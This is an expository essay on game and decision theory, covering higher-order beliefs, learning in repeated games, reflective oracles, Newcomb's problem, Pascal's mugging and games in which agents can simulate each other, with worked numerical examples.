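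An economist who has her own prior over the models can also do better. Suppose she gives 90 per cent to common knowledge that *v* is 1, and 10 per cent to an exchange of messages in which *v* was as likely to be something else as 1. She then observes layers of belief that could arise in the exchange only if at least ten messages arrived. With a 60 per cent loss rate, the probability of the exchange falls to about six in a million. With a 1 per cent loss rate, it is still nearly 5 per cent, and she would need to observe layers that require about 400 messages to reduce it to one in a thousand. Weinstein and Yildiz accept that such a prior permits stronger predictions, but they designed their theorem for situations in which there was no earlier stage and nobody has such a prior.

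### Approximate common knowledge

Ann and Bob would do better without the confirmations. Suppose Ann's computer sends a single message when *v* is 1, and Bob's doesn't reply. Ann invests whenever *v* is 1, and Bob invests whenever he receives the message. He then knows that she is investing, and her expected payoff is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97. Neither wants to change, so a single unconfirmed message can let them coordinate on investing, which they can't do even after a hundred confirmed messages.

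Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, supply the concept that explains this. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone gives it probability at least *p*, everyone gives probability at least *p* to everyone's doing so, and so on. One doesn't have to check the layers separately. It is enough to find an event that satisfies two conditions:

1. Whenever it happens, each player gives probability at least *p* to its having happened.
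2. Whenever it happens, each player gives probability at least *p* to the fact in question.

The arrival of the single message is such an event. Bob is certain of it, Ann gives it a probability of 99 per cent, and both know that *v* is 1, so it is common 0.99-belief that *v* is 1. When the confirmations are on, a player who misses one thinks it slightly more likely than not that the other player has received one message fewer. No event involving *v* = 1 then meets the first condition for any *p* of one-half or more. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) gives a similar example in which extra information destroys common *p*-belief.

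Morris also shows that it matters how one builds the layers. Suppose one checks only separate chains of belief, such as whether Ann thinks it highly likely that Bob thinks it highly likely that Ann believes the fact. For any *p* below 1, Morris constructs cases in which all such chains almost always hold at level *p*, but the fact is never common *r*-belief for a chosen *r* between one-half and *p*.

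So players can coordinate without certainty if they rely on a sufficiently public event. This doesn't fully answer Weinstein and Yildiz, because Ann and Bob also have to agree that messages arrive 99 per cent of the time, and an outsider who can see only twenty layers of belief can't verify that they agree.

### When small noise selects one answer

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that a little uncertainty can determine which equilibrium the players choose. In a global game, each player sees the facts with a small private error. Let *v* now be any number in a range that extends below 0 and above 3, and suppose Ann and Bob each see a slightly inaccurate estimate of it.

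A player who sees an estimate clearly below 0 stays out. A player whose estimate is just above 0 thinks there is about an even chance that the other player has a lower estimate and will stay out. Investing is then worth at most about *v*/2 + (*v* − 3)/2 = *v* − 1.5, which is negative, so this player stays out too. Repeating the argument shows that players stay out at successively higher estimates, up to 1.5. Above 3, investing is always best, and the same reasoning extends this down to 1.5. Each player therefore invests above 1.5 and stays out below it, however small the errors are, so both stay out at *v* = 1.

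Carlsson and van Damme took this as a reason to select the same equilibrium when the players know *v* exactly. But Weinstein and Yildiz point to an example by Morris and Hyun Song Shin in which the players also see a public report. Even when the private estimates are much more accurate than the report, the threshold can be anywhere between 0 and 3. Players with estimates near 1 invest if the report is very favourable and stay out if it is very unfavourable. Small noise may well lead to a unique equilibrium, but which one depends on the kind of noise.

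### Players with finitely many layers

Most people would presumably invest after fifty confirmations, perhaps because they don't follow the argument through a hundred steps or don't expect the other person to. Models of such players, including Kets's, let beliefs stop at a finite layer. Strzalecki's *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (2014) shows that when depth of reasoning is bounded, predictions don't depend on what a model assumes about the most distant layers.

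In the original electronic mail game, suppose a player of depth 0 invests exactly when she knows that *v* is 1. A player of depth 1 expects the other to do this, so he also needs to know that the other knows. Each further level of depth requires one more layer, so a player of depth *k* invests once he has *k* + 1 layers of knowledge that *v* is 1. Further messages don't change his decision. If each message has a 1 per cent chance of being lost, players of depth 3 will therefore usually invest when *v* is 1.

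This depends on how players of depth 0 behave. If they always stay out, so do players of every greater depth. The model replaces an assumption about the hundredth layer with one about where the reasoning starts, and players who disagree about that starting point can still fail to coordinate.

### When cutting the hierarchy is safe

One reliable way to test whether distant layers matter is to carry out the elimination. The actions that survive *k* rounds depend only on the first *k* layers, so if one action is left after three rounds, nothing beyond the third layer can change the decision. If Ann knows that *v* is −1, one round is enough to settle her decision.

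Where players choose quantities instead of yes or no, the effect of distant layers may fade gradually. Weinstein and Yildiz (2006), in *Impact of Higher-Order Uncertainty*, consider two firms with no costs that choose outputs *q*₁ and *q*₂ between 0 and 1. The price is *θ* − *q*₁ − *q*₂, where *θ* is the unknown strength of demand. Write *E*₁ and *E*₂ for the firms' expectations. Firm 1's best output is half its expected *θ* minus half its expected *q*₂. Firm 2's output has the same form, and substituting one into the other repeatedly gives

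*q*₁ = *E*₁[*θ*]/2 − *E*₁*E*₂[*θ*]/4 + *E*₁*E*₂*E*₁[*θ*]/8 − …

Each layer matters half as much as the one before. Ignoring everything beyond layer *k* causes an error of at most 1/2*ᵏ*, so seven layers are enough to keep the error below 0.01.

More generally, suppose that when a player's expectation of the others' actions changes, its best response changes by at most *b* times as much, where *b* is below 1. The error after *k* layers is then at most *bᵏD*, where *D* is the largest possible difference between two of a player's equilibrium actions. If *D* is 1, keeping the error within 0.01 takes up to 44 layers when *b* is 0.9 and up to 459 when *b* is 0.99. Weinstein and Yildiz caution that the required number may be too high to be useful. When *b* is above 1, distant layers can matter more than near ones.

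The investment game doesn't satisfy this condition, because at *v* = 1 a player switches from staying out to investing when the probability that the other invests rises from just below two-thirds to just above.

The stranger's offer shows both possibilities. If he can't send a message and you have settled on a probability that he is a cheat, your first layer of belief is enough to decide, since you should trust him when that probability is below 0.4. If he can send the reassuring message, which a cheat has to pay to forge, then, as before, your best response depends on whether cheats send it, and theirs depends on whether you trust it. Both of your choices survive every round of elimination, so no number of rounds can settle whether you should trust the message.

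## Learning theorems: whether a player can find out which opponent it faces

Experience might show you whether to trust the stranger's message, even though reasoning can't. Suppose he comes back every day with a new deal. You start with rough guesses about how he behaves and update them each evening. If the updates correct your guesses, it may not matter that they were rough at first.

### The grain of truth

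In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied two players who repeat the same game forever. Each knows its own payoffs but not necessarily the other's, and values later payoffs less than earlier ones. Each has a prior over the other's strategies, where a strategy now specifies what to do after every possible history of play, and chooses a best response to that prior. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if each prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategy the opponent actually uses, both players will eventually predict future play accurately, and their play will come to resemble an equilibrium of the repeated game.

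The grain of truth can be very small. If you give the true strategy a probability of one in a thousand, your probability for any sequence of events, however long, is at least a thousandth of the probability under the true strategy. If the true strategy made each day's events twice as likely as you thought, the ratio between the two probabilities would pass 1,000 on the tenth day, so your errors can't stay that large.

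But accurate predictions may come too late to protect you. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that the stranger will always be honest, and a 0.1 per cent chance that he will be honest 99 times and then cheat. After 99 honest deals the odds between these are still 500 to 1, because he would have behaved the same way in either case. If he is the cheat, you find out only when he cheats you on the hundredth deal. The theorem also covers only predictions about what will actually happen. If your prior makes you refuse every deal, you will correctly predict that you gain nothing tomorrow, but you will never learn what he would have done if you had accepted.

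### When the best response is not on the list

If a player lists some possible opponents and gives each a positive probability, its beliefs contain a grain of truth only if the actual opponent is on the list. The actual opponent is also choosing a best response to its own list. So we need a list that includes the best responses to beliefs about the opponents on it.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) recounts an example of such a list, which Kalai and Lehrer gave for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy on the list cooperates until its own fixed day (possibly never) or until either player cheats, and then cheats for ever. If you believe your opponent is using one of these strategies, your best response is to start cheating just before you think they are likely to, and to cheat for ever once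 either of you has cheated. That response is also on the list. But someone had to design the list for this game.

More natural lists fail. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, considers matching pennies with three possible opponents: one who always plays heads, one who always plays tails, and one who tosses a fair coin every round. Suppose Ann wins when the pennies match and Bob wins when they differ. In every later round, one best response for Ann is to copy Bob's first move, and one for Bob is to play the opposite of Ann's first move. Neither strategy is on the list, because none of the three opponents reacts to the other player's moves.

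If both start with heads, Ann plays heads from then on and Bob plays tails. Once Ann has seen Bob play both sides, she is certain he is tossing a coin. Against a coin every choice is equally good, so she has no reason to change, and she loses every later round, even after he has played tails a thousand times in a row.

### Two friends who treat each other as coins

A longer list doesn't necessarily help. In 1993 Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps drew attention to players who each treat the other as a coin of unknown bias, a list with infinitely many members. The following version of their example uses two cafés again. Every day Ann and Bob each choose a café, and each gains 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. Ann thinks that Bob goes to the first café with some fixed probability, which she estimates as

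(1.5 + his visits to the first café so far) / (2.5 + days so far).

Bob does the same for Ann, but at first expects her at the second café with probability 0.6. Since each models the other as a coin, which doesn't react to what they do, neither has a reason to plan ahead, and each goes to the café where the other seems more likely to be.

| Day | Ann's probability that Bob goes to the first | Ann goes to | Bob goes to |
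|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | the first | the second |
| 2 | 0.43 | the second | the first |
| 3 | 0.56 | the first | the second |
| 4 | 0.45 | the second | the first |

The two friends never meet. Both forecasts approach one-half, so each friend expects to meet the other about every second day, and the number of visits to each café seems to confirm this. Anyone watching would notice within a week that the friends alternate between the cafés. Neither friend can consider this pattern, because each models the other as a coin, and no coin alternates by design.

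Now suppose Ann gives a 1 per cent probability to Bob simply alternating between the cafés, starting with the second. By the fourth day she finds this likely enough to go to the first café, where she meets him. On the fifth day she goes to the wrong café because she expects him to alternate, and she drops the hypothesis when he doesn't. From the sixth day they meet at the first café every time. Bob was counting her visits all along, so the hypothesis that led them to meet was false.

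The grain of truth condition guarantees learning, but players can also learn without it. *Fixed points in mortal population games*, an online essay, wrongly claims that learning fails whenever the condition isn't met. For example, a prior spread evenly over a coin's possible biases gives probability zero to a bias of exactly 0.3, but someone who starts with that prior and watches such a coin for long enough will predict it well.

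### Nachbar's theorem

One might hope to find a prior so broad that it always works. Nachbar's theorem shows what stands in the way. He calls the strategies that players regard as normal "conventional", and asks for two things:

1. Whenever both players use conventional strategies, each learns to predict the play.
2. Each player has a best response that is conventional.

He also wants the set of conventional strategies to be neutral, so that the theorist doesn't build the equilibrium into the assumptions. A neutral set doesn't depend on the payoffs, and it treats all players alike and all actions alike. If it contains a strategy, it also contains trivial variants, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. For every strategy that randomises, it contains a deterministic one that takes only actions the randomising one might have taken. The set of all strategies that a computer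 program can carry out is neutral, and so is the set of all strategies that depend only on the last ten rounds.

If neither player has a weakly dominant strategy (one that is never worse than any other) and both are sufficiently impatient, no beliefs meet both demands for both players. In many games, including matching pennies and the café game in which the friends prefer different cafés, this is true however patient the players are.

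Matching pennies shows how the proof works. Suppose Ann's best response is a deterministic conventional strategy *s*. By neutrality, Bob has a conventional strategy that predicts each move of *s* and plays the other side. Ann then loses every round. By the first demand, she would learn to predict Bob's moves and could then start winning, so *s* was not a best response. Randomising doesn't help her, because if a random strategy is a best response, so is every deterministic strategy it could turn into, and at least one of those is conventional.

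In the published version, Nachbar (1997) concludes that each player will choose a strategy that the opponent was certain would not be played. Adding strategies to the set doesn't help, because the best responses become more complicated too. If the set contains every strategy, the second demand holds but the first fails. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalises the result with a different diversity condition.

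Nachbar claims only that players may fail to learn. One can object that his first demand is too strong, since players need to predict only the strategies that the two of them actually choose. But then the theorist has to explain why the players' priors happen to fit those strategies. Nachbar concludes that the players must already be close to equilibrium before they start learning. He adds that a natural principle leads to paradox if taken as a general rule of rationality: that I should believe my opponent capable of whatever is best for me.

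### Foster and Young's theorem

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, assume that each player is unsure of the other's payoffs. They put no restrictions on the players' beliefs, and the players don't have to be Bayesian.

In this version of matching pennies, players A and B play for treats instead of money. If both show heads, B buys A an ice cream, and if both show tails, B buys A a milk shake. If A shows heads and B shows tails, A buys B a coke, and if A shows tails and B shows heads, A buys B a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes any of these treats.

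For both to predict well, at least one must randomise. If A were sure to play heads, B would foresee it and play tails, and A would foresee that. But a rational player randomises only if both actions are worth exactly the same to her. Suppose the history so far leads B to expect heads from A with probability 0.127. To randomise, B needs

0.127 × (buy ice cream) + 0.873 × (eat chips) = 0.127 × (drink coke) + 0.873 × (buy milk shake),

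where each name stands for what that outcome is worth to B. B's forecast depends only on the history and on B's initial beliefs, and only finitely many histories are possible by any given day. If chance drew B's tastes from a continuous range, the probability that they satisfy one of finitely many such equations is zero. So in every round somebody predicts badly.

This argument assumes that players care only about today. The full theorem allows any degree of patience short of valuing the future as much as the present. It starts with a two-player zero-sum game (one player's gain is the other's loss) in which every equilibrium requires both players to use all their actions with some probability. The payoffs are then altered by small random amounts, drawn once from a continuous distribution, and each player sees only its own payoffs. If the alterations are small enough, then for almost all payoffs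 at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never comes close to equilibrium. A player counts as learning to predict if the average squared error of its forecasts goes to zero, which allows occasional bad forecasts.

Foster and Young point out that an outside observer may be unable to detect this failure, because each player may play heads about as often as an equilibrium requires. A player may even know exactly how an average opponent would behave after this history and still be wrong about the actual opponent, who is certain to play tails.

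### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

Finding a constructive answer took more than twenty years. Suppose the players are computer programs and each has a copy of the other. If Ann's program runs Bob's to see what he will do, and Bob's runs Ann's to see what she will do, each run starts another and neither program finishes.

In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano replaced this simulation with a question to a reflective oracle. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult in one step. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program *T* outputs 1 greater than *p*?", where *T* may consult the same oracle.

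A reflective oracle avoids contradiction by answering some questions at random. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one-half, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would output 1, so either answer would be wrong. The oracle instead answers yes half the time and no half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one-half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

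The oracle has a number *q* for every program and input. It answers yes if *p* is below *q* and no if *p* is above *q*, and it may randomise if they are equal. If the program always finishes, *q* is the probability that it outputs 1. If the program sometimes runs forever, the oracle divides the missing probability between the possible outputs.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, used this device to build a class of agents that contains its own best responses. The class consists of everything that a program with access to the oracle can do. To see why it is closed, suppose Ann has to choose between actions *a* and *b*, and scale her payoffs so that their values *V*(*a*) and *V*(*b*) lie between 0 and 1. She writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

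(1 + *V*(*a*) − *V*(*b*)) / 2,

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than one-half. If it says yes, she takes *a*. In a tie the oracle may choose at random, which does her no harm. Ann's best response is therefore a program that consults the oracle, so it belongs to the class. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), draws the consequence that a Bayesian agent with a prior over this class keeps a grain of truth even when its world contains other Bayesian agents of equal power.

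### Known and unknown games

The 2016 proof was mainly about players who don't know the game. Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, say it didn't fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one.

Suppose that players repeat a known game forever, that a program can compute the game's payoffs, and that each player starts with a prior covering the whole class and chooses a best response. Then, for any margin *ε* > 0, there is almost surely a time after which play looks, to within *ε*, like an equilibrium in which no player could gain more than *ε* by changing strategy. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up choosing heads or tails with nearly equal probability, without being told to randomise.

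In an unknown game, the players may not know that there are other players. Playing best responses is no longer enough, because a player may think an action too dangerous to try and so never find out that it is safe. Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling instead. The player picks a hypothesis about its whole environment at random, weighted by the hypothesis's current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. With this method, for every *ε*, the probability that a player is within *ε* of a best response approaches 1.

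That standard compares how well a player does with the best it could do from its current position. A player who tried trusting the stranger and lost everything can easily meet the standard, because nothing it does now makes much difference.

Wyeth and colleagues explain why the earlier impossibility proofs don't apply. Nachbar's proof requires every random strategy to have a deterministic one that never departs from it. But one strategy in the new class goes through the list of all programs, asks the oracle on day *t* what program *t* would do, and does the opposite, so every deterministic program on the list departs from it on some day. Foster and Young's proof draws payoffs from a continuous range, in which almost no number is computable. Here the payoffs must be computable, and the oracle can influence the players' expectations enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

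I think the reply to Nachbar is stronger than the reply to Foster and Young.

An exact tie in payoffs requires infinite precision, so one can't defend it by saying that nobody's taste for ice cream is that precise. A more practical way around Foster and Young's theorem is to consider a player who ignores tiny differences in payoff. She can randomise without an exact tie, and the theorem doesn't cover her because it assumes perfect rationality.

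### Right in the end, but nobody knows when

Wyeth and colleagues show that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, and that the players' strategies can be too. A quantity is computable if a program can find it to any desired precision and then stop. It is limit-computable if a program can produce a series of guesses that approach the right value, without any way to tell how close each guess is.

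You can guess whether the machine that counts upwards will ever stop by answering no until it stops, and then yes. You change your answer at most once, and you are always right in the end. But after a million steps of answering no, you still don't know whether that is your final answer. Similarly, a player who approximates the oracle doesn't know how far off its current guess is when it has to move. Leike and colleagues call their solution "purely theoretical" and suggest that the approximations could lead to practical methods. That may happen, but the approximations are a weak reason to expect it, because their error is unknown.

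No ordinary program can learn to predict every opponent. Nachbar observes that for every forecasting rule there is an opponent who always takes the action the rule rates as less likely. If the rule is a program, this opponent is one too, since it only has to run the rule and reverse the forecast. A bigger program doesn't help, because the opponent grows by the same amount. The opponent does need a copy of the program, though, which a stranger doesn't have.

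The players also have to share the same reflective oracle, out of many possible ones. Suppose Ann's program queries the oracle about where Bob's is more likely to go and follows him, while Bob's does the same with her. Both may go to the first café under one oracle and to the second under another, and each oracle is consistent. If Ann uses one and Bob the other, they miss each other. Wyeth and colleagues admit that a shared oracle is hard to justify, and suggest that members of a common culture might have something like it. Like a common prior, this assumption settles in advance something the players were supposed to find out.

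### Agents that predict themselves

An agent has reason to model itself if the agents it models are also modelling it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. It uses reflective oracles to ensure the grain of truth, and proves that such agents make consistent predictions of one another.

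Their agents don't settle into ordinary equilibria, because an agent's own choice is now evidence about what similar agents will do. In the prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 1.5 and the other gets −1. If you think the other player will do the same as you with probability *s*, your expected payoff is 2*s* − 1 from cooperating and 1.5(1 − *s*) from cheating. Cooperating is better when *s* is above 5/7, or about 0.71. Two copies of the same AI system could reasonably put *s* near 1.

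Many decision theorists reject this reasoning, since your choice doesn't cause the other player's. Even if you accept it, learning may not correct a mistaken *s*. The agents reach a state in which each does best by its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. An agent that always cooperates never sees what the other would have done if the first had cheated.

### An agent smaller than its world

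All these agents can consider every program. But a real agent is a small part of the world it is trying to predict, and its opponent may be larger than it is. The agent can't give a positive probability to a strategy that is too big for it to represent or that it has never thought of.

A player may be able to learn part of the truth. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) considers rules that cover only some events, such as "every second digit repeats the one before". The other digits may follow no computable pattern. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane had shown that the standard idealised predictor, which favours shorter explanations, can fail to learn even this rule. Kusum proves that a predictor with a reflective oracle learns every such rule that can be written as a program.

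The proof compares the predictor with a rival that follows the rule where it applies and copies the predictor everywhere else. The rival also belongs to the predictor's class, so it can't out-predict the predictor by more than a fixed factor. It follows that the expected number of forecasts that miss what the rule allows by more than *ε* is at most

(*K* + *C*) ln 2 / (2*ε*²),

where *K* is the length of the rule in bits and *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. If *K* + *C* is 100 and *ε* is 0.1, the limit is about 3,500 forecasts, or nearly ten years of daily deals.

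Kusum also proves a guarantee that holds for any sequence of events, including one chosen by an enemy. In the café example, Bob went to the second café every time Ann thought the first more likely. The guarantee means that the reflective predictor can't keep making that kind of mistake forever.

These results suggest that a bounded agent should look for reliable partial rules before it tries to model a whole opponent. But they don't show how it could do this, because Kusum's predictor, though ignorant of much of its world, still has the oracle and considers every program. An agent without an oracle can at least notice when its forecasts keep failing, as Ann and Bob could have done by counting the days on which they met.

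A partial rule also protects you only in the cases it covers. If the stranger has repaid every small loan, you may rightly learn to expect him to repay the next one. But he can follow that rule for years and still disappear with the first large sum you lend him.

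## Thought experiments: when the stated rules may themselves be a lie

The stranger who repays every small loan and then disappears has lied about himself. He might also lie about the game, including what the deal pays, whether you can still withdraw, or what he already knows about you. In Harsanyi's construction, a lie is a move by one of the listed types, and everyone knows how often each type lies, but the list comes from an honest modeller. Thought experiments about rational choice usually have an honest narrator too, and doubting the narrator can change the answer.

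### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the best-known example in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. In front of you are a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already forecast your choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected you to take that box alone. Its forecasts are right 99 per cent of the time.

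Under evidential decision theory, your choice is evidence about the forecast. If you take only the opaque box, it probably contains the million, and you expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If you take both, you expect $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. On this view, you should take only the opaque box. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of your choice matter. The million is already in the box or it isn't, and in either case taking both gets you $1,000 more, so you should take both. Philosophers still disagree about which argument is right.

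Both arguments assume that whoever told you how the predictor fills the box was telling the truth.

### What the simulated chooser hears

A predictor might forecast your choice by running a simulation of you. In the online essay *Omega lies* (Omega is the usual name for a perfectly reliable predictor), Stuart Armstrong points out that the simulated you is then falsely told that the predictor has already made its decision, when it is actually waiting for the simulation's answer.

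The lie is plainer in a related problem called the counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for some money. If it lands heads, Omega pays you a much larger sum, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. To predict this by simulation, Omega has to tell a simulated you that the coin landed tails when it actually landed heads. The simulation is informative only if the simulated you believes this. According to Armstrong, a predictor that uses another method doesn't strictly lie to anyone, but it still estimates how you would react to a false statement that you believed because Omega is trustworthy.

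Readers of the essay suggested two ways the predictor could avoid lying. It could predict your choice without simulating you, as a programmer can often tell what a short program will return without running it. This seems harder for a decision that draws on much of your reasoning. The predictor could also say, "Either I am simulating you, or I have already predicted your choice," which is true whether you are the simulation or the real person.

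The second suggestion changes the problem for a causal reasoner. Let *s* be the probability that you are the simulation, and suppose you care only about what the real you receives. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If you are real, taking both gains you $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better when

1,000,000*s* > 1,000(1 − *s*),

that is, when *s* is above 1/1,001. A causal reasoner who believes the false statement takes both boxes, while one who hears the true statement will probably take one.

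### Adding distrust to the problem

A common reply to worries about trickery is that decision theorists should work out what to do about an honest predictor before they consider dishonest ones, just as students of mechanics solve problems with frictionless pulleys before they add friction. This is a fair defence of using Newcomb's problem to study the dispute between evidential and causal reasoning, which would exist even if everybody were honest. But a little friction changes the answer only slightly, and a little dishonesty may change it much more.

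Suppose the setup is honest with probability *h*, and otherwise the opaque box is empty whatever you do. Suppose also that your choice is no evidence about whether the setup is honest. On evidential reasoning, you expect

one box: 990,000*h*

both boxes: 1,000 + 10,000*h*.

Taking one box is better when 980,000*h* is above 1,000, which means *h* must be above about 0.00102. Even if you are 99 per cent sure that the offer is a hoax, you expect $9,900 from taking one box and only $1,100 from taking both.

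Now add a trickster, with probability *d*, who predicts just as well but puts in the million only for people it expects to take both boxes. The expected amounts become

one box: 990,000*h* + 10,000*d*

both boxes: 1,000 + 10,000*h* + 990,000*d*,

and one box is better when *h* − *d* is above about 0.00102. If *h* is 0.003 and *d* is 0.001, you should take one box. If *d* is 0.0025 instead, you should take both. Few people could say which of these figures better describes their opinion of a trickster they have only just imagined. You can ignore the problem if an honest predictor seems much more likely than this trickster, but not if both seem far-fetched.

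Stories about the predictor often include a record of past successes as evidence that the stated rules are true, but such a record rules out only some deceptions. If you have watched a thousand people open their boxes and find what the honest rule implies, you can dismiss the idea that the opaque box is always empty. But the predictor might have produced those results by a trick, as a stage magician does. It might offer the game only to people who are easy to predict, or it might have followed the honest rule a thousand times so that you would trust it today.

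Causal decision theory does not use *h* or *d*. Taking both boxes gives you $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, regardless of who filled the opaque box or why. A causal reasoner who is sure of not being a simulation therefore takes both, however distrustful they are.

### Possible agents with opposite demands

The threshold of 0.00102 depends on the size of the prize. If the opaque box might hold a trillion dollars, and you value money in proportion to its amount, the threshold falls to about one in a billion. The larger the prize, the more the choice depends on whether the honest predictor is more likely than the trickster, rather than on how likely each is.

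The same difficulty affects Blaise Pascal's argument for believing in God. He argued that if there is any chance that God exists and rewards believers with infinite happiness, the expected value of believing is infinite, so you should believe. The many-gods reply is that another god might reward only those who follow a different religion, or only those who refuse to believe for the sake of a reward. Each choice then has some chance of infinite happiness, so comparing expected values no longer tells you which to make.

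Pascal's mugging, which Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2007, replaces the infinite reward with a very large finite one. A stranger asks for $10 and says that he has powers from outside our universe, which he will use to give you something worth 10²⁵ dollars. You don't believe him, but you can't be completely certain that he is lying. Let *p* be the probability that paying him gets you this benefit, and *q* the probability that paying him loses you a benefit of the same size, perhaps because a second such being dislikes people who give in. You should pay if

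(*p* − *q*) × 10²⁵ > 10.

If *p* and *q* are exactly equal, the possible effects of the two beings cancel out and you keep your money. But if *p* is 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ and *q* is 1.0 × 10⁻²⁰, paying is worth about $10,000. If the two figures are swapped, paying loses you about $10,000. You have no evidence that could settle such probabilities to within 10%, and no reason to think they are exactly equal. One could argue that *p* should be larger because the mugger is making a claim, while nobody speaks for the second being. But making the claim takes him no effort, so it is weak evidence. And if you answer that *p* is too small to justify paying, he can promise more to make up for it.

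### De Blanc's theorem

You could resist the mugger if larger promises were always unlikely enough to offset their size. The contributions of all the possible agents might then add up to a definite total. De Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that, for a broad class of reasoners, these contributions don't add up to a definite total.

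His agent enters a number into an unknown environment and gets a number back. Its utility, or payoff, depends on the number returned. The proof makes three assumptions:

1. The agent considers every computable rule that fits the finitely many results it has already seen.
2. It gives each of these rules a positive probability, and a program can compute a positive lower limit for that probability from the rule's description.
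3. Its utility has no limit, and in absolute value it is always at least as large as some unbounded function that a program can compute.

The expected utility of an input *k* that the agent hasn't tried is the sum, over all rules *f*, of

*p*(*f*) × *U*(*f*(*k*)).

Such a sum can't converge if infinitely many of its terms are 1 or more in size. To find such terms, suppose all programs are numbered, and let *B*(*n*) be the largest result that any of the first *n* programs gives for the input *k*, ignoring those that never finish. No computable function can stay above *B* forever. If one did, it could be used to write a program that computes a number too large for any program that early in the list to produce, including itself, which is impossible. One divided by the lower limit on a rule's probability is computable, so infinitely many rules have a utility, positive or negative, that is larger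 in size than one divided by their probability. For each of these rules, the product of probability and utility is at least 1 in size.

A few words can describe a number far too long to write out, so as a description gets longer, the payoff it promises can grow faster than its probability falls. The theorem doesn't require a mugger. If its assumptions hold, the agent can't compute an expected utility even for an everyday choice, such as trying a new breakfast cereal.

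More experience doesn't solve the problem. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that interacts with its environment repeatedly and chooses a policy, or strategy. Infinitely many rules still fit the agent's observations, however many it has made. If utility has no computable upper or lower limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. This version assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, which de Blanc suggests is perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption. It is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their friends and not about their friends. He lists dropping this assumption as one way to avoid the problem, along with considering fewer rules or using a utility function that no program can compute.

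The simplest solution is to bound utility, which guarantees that every sum converges. (The players with reflective oracles also consider every program, but their payoffs are bounded.) With a bound, you can also work out when to stop considering strange possibilities. If the best and worst outcomes are *R* units apart, and the possibilities you haven't examined have total probability *δ*, they can change the comparison between two actions by at most *δR*.

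If nothing could be worth more than $10 billion to you, you keep your $10 unless *p* exceeds *q* by more than one in a billion. But someone has to choose the limit. With a limit of $10,000, you would ignore the mugger unless the difference were above one in a thousand, but you would also be indifferent between two enormous benefits even if one were much larger than the other. So bounded utility guarantees an answer, but if the limit is high, the answer can still depend on the difference between two tiny probabilities.

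### When agents can run each other

Newcomb's predictor is imaginary, but anyone with a copy of a computer program can run it to see what it does. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes Alice, who could let an AI system owned by a company called Bobble manage her $100,000. If she trusts the system and it cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it cheats, she loses $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. If she walks away, both get nothing. In equilibrium, Bobble is likely to cheat, so she walks away.

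Suppose Bobble now gives Alice the code, and for $7,000 she can run the system in isolation to find out what it will do. As in the earlier example of checking a stranger's references, the two sides can settle on mixed strategies. A test saves Alice $100,000 whenever the system would have cheated, so she is indifferent about testing when the probability of cheating is 7%. Bobble earns a certain $25,000 by cooperating. By cheating, it earns $150,000 if Alice trusts blindly and nothing if she tests, so it is indifferent between cooperating and cheating when she trusts blindly one time in six. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

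Alice tests five times in six at any positive price below $20,000. Lowering the price within that range only reduces cheating. Kovařík and colleagues prove that when a lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, a sufficiently cheap test allows an equilibrium that is better for both sides.

Tests can also harm both parties. In another of their examples, two people can start a business together, and one of them would then protect her share of the profits with a password. If her partner can easily simulate her choice of password, he will steal the money. She foresees this and never joins the business, so both lose what they would have earned.

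The test of Bobble's system reveals exactly what it will do, even if it chooses at random. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) consider a test that reveals only the odds of each choice. Suppose, again in thousands of dollars, that Alice and Bob each gain 20 from cooperation, that Bob takes 100 from Alice if he cheats, and that the test costs 2. Once Alice has paid for the test, she will trust any program that cooperates more than 100/120, or about 83 per cent, of the time. Bob has no reason to offer much more than that, so she would gain almost nothing by trusting his program and wouldn't recover the 2. She therefore doesn't test, and she walks away as before.

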